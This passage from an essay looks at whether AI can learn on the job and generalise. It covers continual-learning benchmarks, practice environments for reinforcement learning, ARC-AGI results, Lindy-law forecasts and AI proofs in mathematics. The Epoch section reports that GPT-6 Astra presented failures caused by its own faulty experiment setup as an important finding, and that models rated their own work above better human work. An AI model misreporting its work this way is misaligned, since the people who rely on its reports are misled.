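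HOPE is also small. It has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has around a trillion. The roboticist Chris Paxton called HOPE "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Small size alone is a weak objection, since the transformer also began small. But when an investor asked how far Nested Learning went towards continual learning, its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said it might be enough but that he doubted it.

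Sutton, who considers lifelong learning central to intelligence, is much more confident about forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method that repeatedly resets a few little-used units so that a network can keep learning. Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues tried this method and two others on a test they built from the online game Agar.io, in which play never restarts, and none did well. They concluded that the difficulty went beyond balancing stability against plasticity. That result fits Liu's list better than Sutton's confidence.

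### Whether good notes would be enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, Sutton and Sutskever, wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem". He saw it as a major bottleneck to general intelligence and didn't expect anyone to remove it within a few years. On his account, a model is like an intern who may be brilliant but never learns how her particular office gets things done.

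Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks learning on the job is a fascinating puzzle that has distracted researchers. He wrote that if developers just keep scaling their systems, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

The "prosaic" case includes a plan for learning on the job. After each task, the model writes short notes that go into the context of every later session, and longer documentation that it can look up on a disk. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have a new model that can compress the old notes and write better ones. People need to store lessons in their brains' connections because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, but a model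 with a huge context window doesn't have that limit.

Developers could also train for this directly. A model finishes a task and writes notes, and fresh copies then attempt similar and dissimilar tasks with those notes in their context. The grader scores the copies' work and subtracts a small penalty for the length of the notes. Reinforcement learning would favour notes that help when they are relevant and do no harm when they aren't. Every part of this procedure already exists, so it answers the plan test fairly well, although nobody has shown that it produces a model that keeps getting better at a job for months.

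The best argument against it is that notes may not give a model real understanding. If a model had read nothing written since 1930, a million tokens of notes on modern physics would let it look up many results, but training it on modern physics would probably do far more to help it understand the subject. Models mostly seem to recombine concepts they already have when they learn from context, and they handle large amounts of closely connected new material badly. Patel's worry applies most to jobs in which experience changes how someone sees a problem. Settling disputes with suppliers may be such a job, but filling in hospital forms is not.

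The speed of recent progress is some evidence for Lambert's view. Researchers let models work in the same environment for up to 72 hours and found that the speed at which the best models learned from it had doubled about every three months since September 2025. This didn't require solving catastrophic forgetting, since agents can learn during a run with frozen weights. The finding leaves open whether the improvement carries over to the next job.

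Perfect memory would be the wrong goal anyway. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) that holding on to everything can slow a learner down when the world keeps changing. For example, a colleague who has learned to reject every pump from that factory should stop once the supplier fixes its fittings. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen also writes that the field spent years on the wrong problems.

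### Did the first nine problems help with the tenth?

Ordinary benchmarks cannot settle any of this, because they treat each task as if it were the system's first. In a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026), Asawa asked whether a model working on its tenth problem benefits from the first nine. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six series of related problems, 301 problems in total.

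In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries on each question and gets a higher score if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. In other series, agents fix bugs in a shared codebase, play poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, or forecast furniture sales.

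The team runs each system twice, once with its history and once with its memory wiped before every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history brings:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system averages 0.40 out of 1 without its history and 0.55 with it, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The gain compares each system with itself, so it doesn't count what a strong model could already do. The table gives the published gains from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* beside those on its leaderboard in late November 2026.

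| How the system remembers | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Keeps the full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
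| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full history beat written notes, which weakens the case that no new idea is needed. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did about as well as the full history, but the two figures for GPT-5.4's notes differ so much that small gaps are probably not reliable. The tests also favour full histories because the series of problems are short. The longest has 120 problems, whereas notes are supposed to be most useful over months, when the history no longer fits in the model's context window.

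Agents often held on to an early wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it, or drew a general rule from a coincidence. In the series on patient survival, where each medical study defined its variables differently, even the top system learned almost nothing from its experience. Giving the agents more room for notes would not fix this, because they were drawing the wrong lessons.

It is still hard to tell from these gains how far the systems are from human ability. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some tasks but has not published any, so nobody knows whether an expert would gain 40% or 90%. The leaderboard had not added any systems since the paper, so it did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. None of the 12 systems changes its weights, so the benchmark has not yet compared keeping notes with the weight-changing methods that might replace it.

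*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how the order of tasks affects how much experience an agent carries over in programming, research and language tasks. It compared controlled series, built so that a later task can reuse an earlier solution, piece of evidence or way of working, with ordinary series, where such reuse isn't guaranteed. The controlled series showed clear differences between memory designs. In ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. The new colleague's month is closer to an ordinary series, since nobody arranges her tasks so that earlier ones prepare her for later ones.

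The simulated office in *MetaClaw* (2026) resembles her month most closely. One part of the paper's benchmark covers 30 workdays, with 10 to 15 questions a day. The agent learns how it did on each question before it attempts the next, and the office's rules change in response to feedback from users.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests agents on more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, then investigates a faulty counter, and ends by writing a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once.

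Those numbers may not reflect a failure to learn. A system that learned nothing and had a steady 75% chance of passing each level would finish about 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of all levels, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. Because later levels are harder, a steady pass rate could even hide some learning. Only a comparison with the same system after a memory reset could show whether it learned, and *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that it did not run one. It did find that the same six models passed 28.2% of levels on average in one harness and 16.8% in another, so engineers still have a good deal to gain without changing the weights.

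### Sholto Douglas's prediction for 2026

Some people at the leading laboratories expected continual learning to be solved soon. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that it was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, then predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. He made the remark on the podcast No Priors, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Karpathy gave no date, but thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution.

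By early December 2026, no leading laboratory had released a general model that learns lasting skills in its weights from each user's work. All 17 combinations of model and harness in *Continual Learning Exam* had frozen weights. When Astra came out in September, its notes were an experimental feature, and the reports of a breakthrough at a smaller laboratory were still rumours. Amodei had said in February that continual learning might take another year or two. If "solved" means that a released model learns as an employee does, Douglas will have been wrong unless such a model comes out before the end of the year.

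His word "satisfying" is open to interpretation, though. A system with good notes can already use the right hospital form in week four, and some customers will find that satisfying. The gains on *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that getting steadily better at a job is much further from solved, at least for the models of early 2026.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, sells the closest thing on the market to a model that learns on the job by updating its weights. It has trained its Composer model on customers' real sessions and released updates as often as every five hours. This is reinforcement learning on a fast schedule, and it needed no new principle. But all customers share the model, so unlike an employee, it learns what helps programmers in general rather than how one company likes its work done. This training also needs quick feedback, such as a programmer rejecting a suggested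 change, which a dispute with a supplier seldom provides.

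## Whether current training generalises as people do

Frequent retraining makes Cursor's model better at the work its customers already give it. A new employee gets better both at her assigned work and at tasks she hasn't tried, because what she learns about one ordering system helps her with the next. Researchers call this generalisation and disagree about how much of it current training produces.

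Amodei and others who favour scaling expect varied training to produce broad ability. Their critics think developers are adding skills one at a time, and that benchmark results obscure this because developers train on tasks similar to those in the tests. Sutskever made the critics' case to Dwarkesh Patel by describing two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought models resemble the first student, only more so, since companies collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

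### How developers build and grade a practice environment

To train a model to use the colleague's ordering system, a laboratory needs a working copy of the system, a starting point such as a half-finished order from a hospital, an instruction, and a grader. The model clicks and types, and the software returns a new screen after each action. At the end, the grader checks whether the database contains the right form with every field filled in. Developers call this setup a reinforcement-learning environment.

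Kourabi and Patel (Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that more than 35 companies sell these packages. A copy of a website, such as a food delivery service's, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. The buyer pays once and can reuse the copy to train later models. Builders can also combine copies. For example, a model fixing a program might get a message halfway through, in an imitation of the office chat service Slack, asking for a different feature.

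Programming environments are in the greatest demand, and software can do much of the work of building them. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 pull requests, which are changes programmers proposed to shared code. An LLM wrote instructions for installing each program. Software then ran the program's tests before and after the change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests. During training, the model sees the broken program and has to make the failing tests pass. Other developers create extra tasks by planting bugs in working programs.

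Most office work has no such tests, so laboratories hire lawyers, doctors and finance professionals to write tasks, solutions and rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer). A rubric for the supplier dispute might award one point for quoting the agreed delivery date and another for proposing a way to share the cost.

The scores matter only in comparison with one another. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training procedure subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375. Each pass counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375, so the weights shift towards whatever the three good attempts had in common. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a 63%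 chance in 100. Kourabi and Patel note that harder tasks need more attempts for this reason.

### What the spending on environments implies

Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that these purchases are hard to reconcile with the companies' short forecasts. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them now on copies of browsers and spreadsheets, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. A person who has used one ordering system can usually learn another in a morning without first practising on a replica.

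A defender of current training can reply that companies don't need models to learn as people do if they can afford to train them on nearly everything. At $20,000 each, copies of 10,000 websites and programs would cost $200 million, a fifth of what Kourabi and Patel believe one data supplier, Surge, takes in each year. A company also pays for this training only once, however many instances of the model it runs, whereas each human employee has to learn separately. The training may also improve models at tasks it doesn't cover, as Amodei hopes.

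A model that can't generalise beyond the situations covered in training will have trouble with rare ones. Suppose a job involves 1,000 kinds of situation, where the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Training on the 500 most common kinds would cover about 91% of what happens. But if 20 situations came up each day, all of them would be familiar on only about 14% of days. On the other days, the model would need to generalise or ask for help with a rare situation such as the supplier dispute.

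The spending fits both readings, since a company would buy varied environments whether it wanted each skill separately or hoped for broader ability. Kourabi and Patel attribute models' better slides and spreadsheets directly to extra reinforcement learning on such work, which supports the critics. They also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. That shows how powerful the later training is, but it doesn't show how far the learning generalised. Measuring that requires testing models on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

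### Words heard and words read

Critics also point to how much material a model needs. Gilkerson and colleagues recorded American families for a 2017 study, and the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, cite it for an estimate that children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year. At the upper figure, a 13-year-old has heard about 91 million words. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the ratio is

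(15 trillion × 0.75) / (7 million × 13) ≈ 124,000

With the lower figure, the ratio is about 433,000. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need 1.6 million years to hear as many words as the model was trained on. Benson-Tilsen's proposed test is a model as good as today's, trained on a thousandth of the human text. That would still be about 124 childhoods' worth of words.

People disagree about what this arithmetic means, and the comparison is complicated because the child and the model learn different things. Llama's training text covered law, medicine and dozens of languages, which is more than any 13-year-old knows. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, some models trained on at most 100 million words did better on a set of language tests than models trained on trillions. But the BabyLM models could not have handled a customer's complaint, which a 13-year-old could make a fair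 attempt at. Models therefore use some of the extra data to acquire knowledge that no person has, and some to acquire abilities that people learn from far less.

Another objection is that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, while a model starts from random numbers. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining may belong somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, so comparing it with childhood alone would make little sense. This would explain why the ratio is so large, but it helps the engineering case less than it seems to. A genome is too small to hold trillions of words, so evolution must have passed on something compact, such as a better way of learning or a useful initial arrangement of the brain. Developers don't know how to build that in and can only hope that a huge amount of text will substitute for it.

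Children also see, and LeCun has often pointed out that words are a small part of what they take in. On one of his estimates, the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which comes to about 115 trillion bytes over the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. Llama's training text, at roughly four bytes per token, comes to about 60 trillion bytes, so by this measure the child has received about twice as much data. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk. Sight is therefore a poor explanation of how children learn language from so few words, though it may explain how they learn that dropped cups fall.

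The last objection is that the calculation measures training rather than the finished model that people use, which can learn a new task from a few examples in its context window. On this view, one should compare the colleague's first morning on an unfamiliar ordering system to the model's first hour on it, and exclude the colleague's education and the model's training. Chollet would include both, because his definition of intelligence counts prior knowledge and experience against a learner. Still, his ARC-AGI tests were the best-known attempt to measure this kind of fast learning, and their results have changed greatly.

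### From puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the left grid into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill the inside of every closed loop with yellow. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* describes this version as a test of basic fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new. LeGris and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that the average participant solved 64% of the harder public set, and that almost 99% of the puzzles across both public sets were solved by at least one participant.

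ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. ARC Prize included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the average test-taker scored about 60%.

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can finish every game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human results came from about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles.

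The table compares early scores with the best listed in ARC Prize's *Results* by late November 2026. The early score for GPT-5 comes from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*.

| Version | What it asks | Early scores | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find one rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-3 (2020): 0%; GPT-4o (2024): 5% | 98.5%, by several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Find rules that combine or depend on context | GPT-5 (August 2025): 9.9% | 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 |
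| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn a game by playing it | GPT-5.4 (March 2026): 0.3% | 100%, by GPT-6.2 |

Each version of ARC-AGI lasted a shorter time than the one before. On the first, models took more than four years to go from zero to above 85%, a mark they passed in December 2024 when an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. On the second, they passed 90% within 16 months. On the third, the best score was 7.8% in early July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2% on July 24, and GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% in early September. In this case, the progress fits Conjecture's claim that no obstacle would last six months once people worked on it.

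### How Astra learned the games

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
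| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Keeping earlier work available mattered much more than how long Astra reasoned. With OpenAI's features and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra did far better than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The better results also cost less, but they were still expensive compared with paying people, who got $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. A person attempted about nine games in a session, so a finished game cost about $18. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid people for more than 1,000 finished games.

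Experience is a separate measure from money, though, and Astra used less of it than people did. With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning, it beat the median person on most levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. The median covers only the players who finished the level, which made it harder for Astra to beat. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

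Astra's play is also some evidence against Chollet's diagnosis that models can't assemble a new procedure on the spot. It invented a shorthand in its notes for objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate trial, with a more elaborate harness that let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a path-finding program, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and then checked its predictions against the screen. That is very close to assembling a procedure for an unfamiliar task. However, this trial measures the model and its tools together, and the human players had no such tools.

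Critics can still reasonably object that the format of the main test may have been familiar to Astra, even though the games were new. ARC Prize had published sample games in March, and a laboratory could build thousands of similar ones to train on. There is a precedent for such practice, since Chollet wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had trained the version of o3 he tested on three quarters of the first test's public training puzzles. Astra still had to discover each game's rules, so it did learn, but if it had practised on the format, that learning would be narrower than the score suggests.

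Results from other models show that success in one format can imply little about success in another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored nearly the same on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at 81.7% and 83.9%, but they scored 2.6% and 72.4% on the games. ARC Prize lists a single score for each model without naming the harness, so differences in harness may explain part of this gap, though probably not all of it. A person who can solve the puzzles would rarely be helpless at the games.

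Epoch AI got a less encouraging result from a richer game, the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. Models played it repeatedly, but *The Epoch Brief* (July 8, 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. This was before Astra, so the result may be out of date. ARC Prize warns that its own games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

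### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and analysing data. Staff grade each result by hand against a rubric, using the standard they would apply to a human employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Anything less means that somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

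In October, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Astra's worst reported mistake was an error of judgment in a small experiment on other models, where it set their output limit too low and 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer had made a clean and simple one. Both models did better at clearly defined work such as programming than at picking up a pattern from examples, which new employees do all the time.

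In the November round, none of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task, but Hong found that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no higher than its predecessor in October, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, only Anthropic's model had become better at Epoch's work, although both companies' new models scored higher than their predecessors on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two new models had nearly equal index scores despite the 17-point difference in their task averages.

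The models also tended to rate their own output above better work by humans. This matters for training as well as for employers, because some companies are trying to have models write the grading rubrics for practice environments, Kourabi and Patel report. A model that misjudges what makes a chart clear could write a rubric that rewards crowded charts, and training on that rubric would then make the fault worse.

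The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because the tasks come from a single research organisation, its own staff set the standard, and a rubric can give as much credit for an easy item as for a hard one. A model that scores 82% may therefore have much more than 18% of the difficulty left to overcome. The errors are still informative, because misreading one's own faulty experiment is a serious mistake in research however the tasks are marked.

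### Why high scores can leave work unfinished

Test builders need tasks that a program or a fixed procedure can mark quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this with searching under a streetlight, because the easily marked tasks are clean and have clear endings. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, AI systems produce finished pieces of work from 44 occupations, and experts compare them with a professional's. By early 2026, the experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's about 71% of the time. In the same period, Epoch's Anson Ho gave AI systems three of his own tasks, and they failed at all three. When asked to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

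The tasks in GDPval are realistic in content, but somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the right documents. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that GDPval and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation. On her first day with the supplier dispute, the colleague has to find out who promised what and which of several old emails matters. AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis, tries to include this part of the job by scattering each project's information over thousands of messages, transcripts and files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

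Average scores of this kind are easy to misread. If a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, it would meet all 20 on about 2% of tasks. Criteria are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task fails many at once, and a client may forgive a small fault. Even so, a model with a high average may still produce almost no work that an employer could use unchecked. Usable work can also arrive suddenly, because at 98% per criterion the same model would meet all 20 on about 67% of tasks.

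There are signs of such a rise. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. When the benchmark came out, the best system completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though a better harness accounts for some of the gain. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its own test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

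A single overall score can't show which jobs AI will take over next. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the Epoch index by subject. Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software. Another test reversed the order that Epoch found in its own work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first although it is weak at software engineering. People also have uneven strengths, but a company can usually predict a person's weaknesses. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models' gaps are harder to describe now because they are no longer simple errors.

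A record score on an established test is weak evidence of generalisation, because developers have had time to practise on the test's format. The score could come from broad ability or from training that covered similar tasks. A model's first score on a new kind of task is better evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on games that ordinary people could learn by playing, although test designers look for tasks that current models fail, which pushes first scores down. Fable 5.2 met most of the criteria on Epoch's office tasks, which were not chosen from a published format that developers could copy. The model has learned a great deal that carries over to work it never practised, but not yet enough to finish that work without someone checking it.

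## How long a missing idea would take to find

If training on more kinds of work never produces a system that can finish a colleague's job unchecked, someone will have to discover a better method. People who expect this often conclude that human-level AI is far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed that conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He assumed for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI, and asked how long it would take to find whatever comes next.

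### Alexander's estimate

Alexander lists the main steps towards today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. Critics of LLMs want to go back to one of these steps and develop AI differently from there. LeCun, for example, would keep deep learning and replace the LLM, so on his view AGI needs an advance about as large as the transformer, which was the last one of that size and came nine years ago.

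To turn nine years into a forecast, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. There is an even chance that we are in the second half of the gap, and then at most nine years remain. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter. In that case the nine years make up at least three quarters of the gap, so at most three years remain. In general, if the last advance came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

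P(t) = t / (a + t)

With a = 9, this gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. If the missing idea is as large as deep learning, a is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a paradigm shift should see a 25% chance of one within three to five years. Many believers in LLMs expect AGI to take about that long.

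The formula also allows for very long waits. With a = 9, there is a 10% chance that the next advance takes more than 81 years. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after the networks of 1967, would have given even odds of another large step by 1985. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The formula gives a 21% chance of waiting at least those 34 years, so the delay doesn't refute it, but a planner who relied only on the even odds would have been badly misled.

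### More than one missing idea

Alexander's estimate is for a single advance, and Hassabis thought AI might need two. If two independent advances are missing and researchers look for both at once, both have to arrive, so the chance is squared:

P(t) = [t / (a + t)]²

With a = 9, the chance of finding both ideas within three years is only about 6%, and it takes nine years to reach 25%, instead of the three years for a single idea. If nobody can start on the second idea until the first is found, and the second search has the same odds, the chance at nine years falls from 25% to about 18%. But the two discoveries may not be independent. One might close several gaps or make the next easier, and then the odds would be closer to those for a single advance.

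The table applies both formulas to four advances on Alexander's list.

| Last advance of the size needed | Years ago | One missing: 25% and 50% points | Two missing, sought in parallel: 25% and 50% points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months, 2 years | 2 years, 5 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years, 9 years | 9 years, 22 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years, 16 years | 16 years, 39 years |
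| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years, 59 years | 59 years, 142 years |

The choice of row affects the estimate more than the number of ideas does. Khoja and Hiscott, who expect memory to need one standard breakthrough, belong in the first row, which gives an even chance of finding it within two years. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is unlike anything the field has, so he might reasonably choose the last row, where reaching an even chance takes 59 years. They can't use the formula to choose between the rows, because the right row depends on how large the missing idea is, and they disagree about that.

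Advances are also hard to count, as the reasoning models showed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, write that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year. They attribute most of this fall to many small changes, and less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

Patel and Han (2026) separated two sources of such gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the remaining gap closes in this way, there will be no single discovery for the formula to predict. However, the experiment scored models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. It measured how efficiently a model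 gains abilities that models already have, and would not have detected an ability that none of them has, such as learning on the job for a month.

### Effort, and the delay before use

Alexander argues that fields use up their easy ideas as they age but also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out. He thinks Lindy's law overstates the wait for the next idea in AI because the field has grown so fast.

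Growth in research effort could make the wait much shorter. Suppose effort doubles every three years. If the last three years count as one unit of effort, the six years before them add 0.75 units, for a total of 1.75 over nine years. The next three years alone would bring two units. If the formula applies to effort instead of calendar time, the 25% point falls from three years to 13 months, and the 50% point falls from nine years to less than three.

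But much of that effort goes into improving LLMs, as Alexander himself argues. He thinks leading laboratories won't risk money on new paradigms while scaling still works, and that if it stops working, they will need only a few months to try the alternatives they already have. This assumes that the right idea is among those alternatives. It may be if LeCun or Chollet is right, but Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen think nobody has it yet. LeCun's AMI Labs and Sutskever's SSI have already raised billions of dollars between them to look for other approaches.

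An idea also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks that most of that time went into scaling up, and that companies, having now done this, could quickly give a new method enough computing power to match a human brain. Recent examples suggest a shorter delay, though not a negligible one. Full-duplex speech took about 21 months to get from Moshi to GPT-Live. Reasoning training may have taken over a year to spread from one leading laboratory to another. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still being updated in late 2026) notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A delay of two years would move Alexander's 25% point from three years to five.

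Some ideas are also hard to recognise. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help small models very little and large ones a lot. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times more efficient in a modest run and four times more efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that tests ideas in small runs first could discard the right one.

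### What AI and people contributed to mathematics in 2026

Alexander expects research to speed up further once AI systems contribute to it. Mathematics is the best place to test whether AI systems can produce ideas, because some of its problems have gone unsolved for generations and a computer can check the answers.

At first the results were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried a Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who led some of this work, said an expert might have got any one of the results with a few months' effort.

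*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how progress then became much faster. In May an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern.

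In August, Anthropic reported that an employee who was not a mathematician had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. The employee, who gave it little except encouragement, told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted, up from 41.6%. People had already supplied all the main ingredients, in recent theorems by several mathematicians and a paper published in 2000, but nobody had combined them before Claude did.

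Alpöge did much more in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages.

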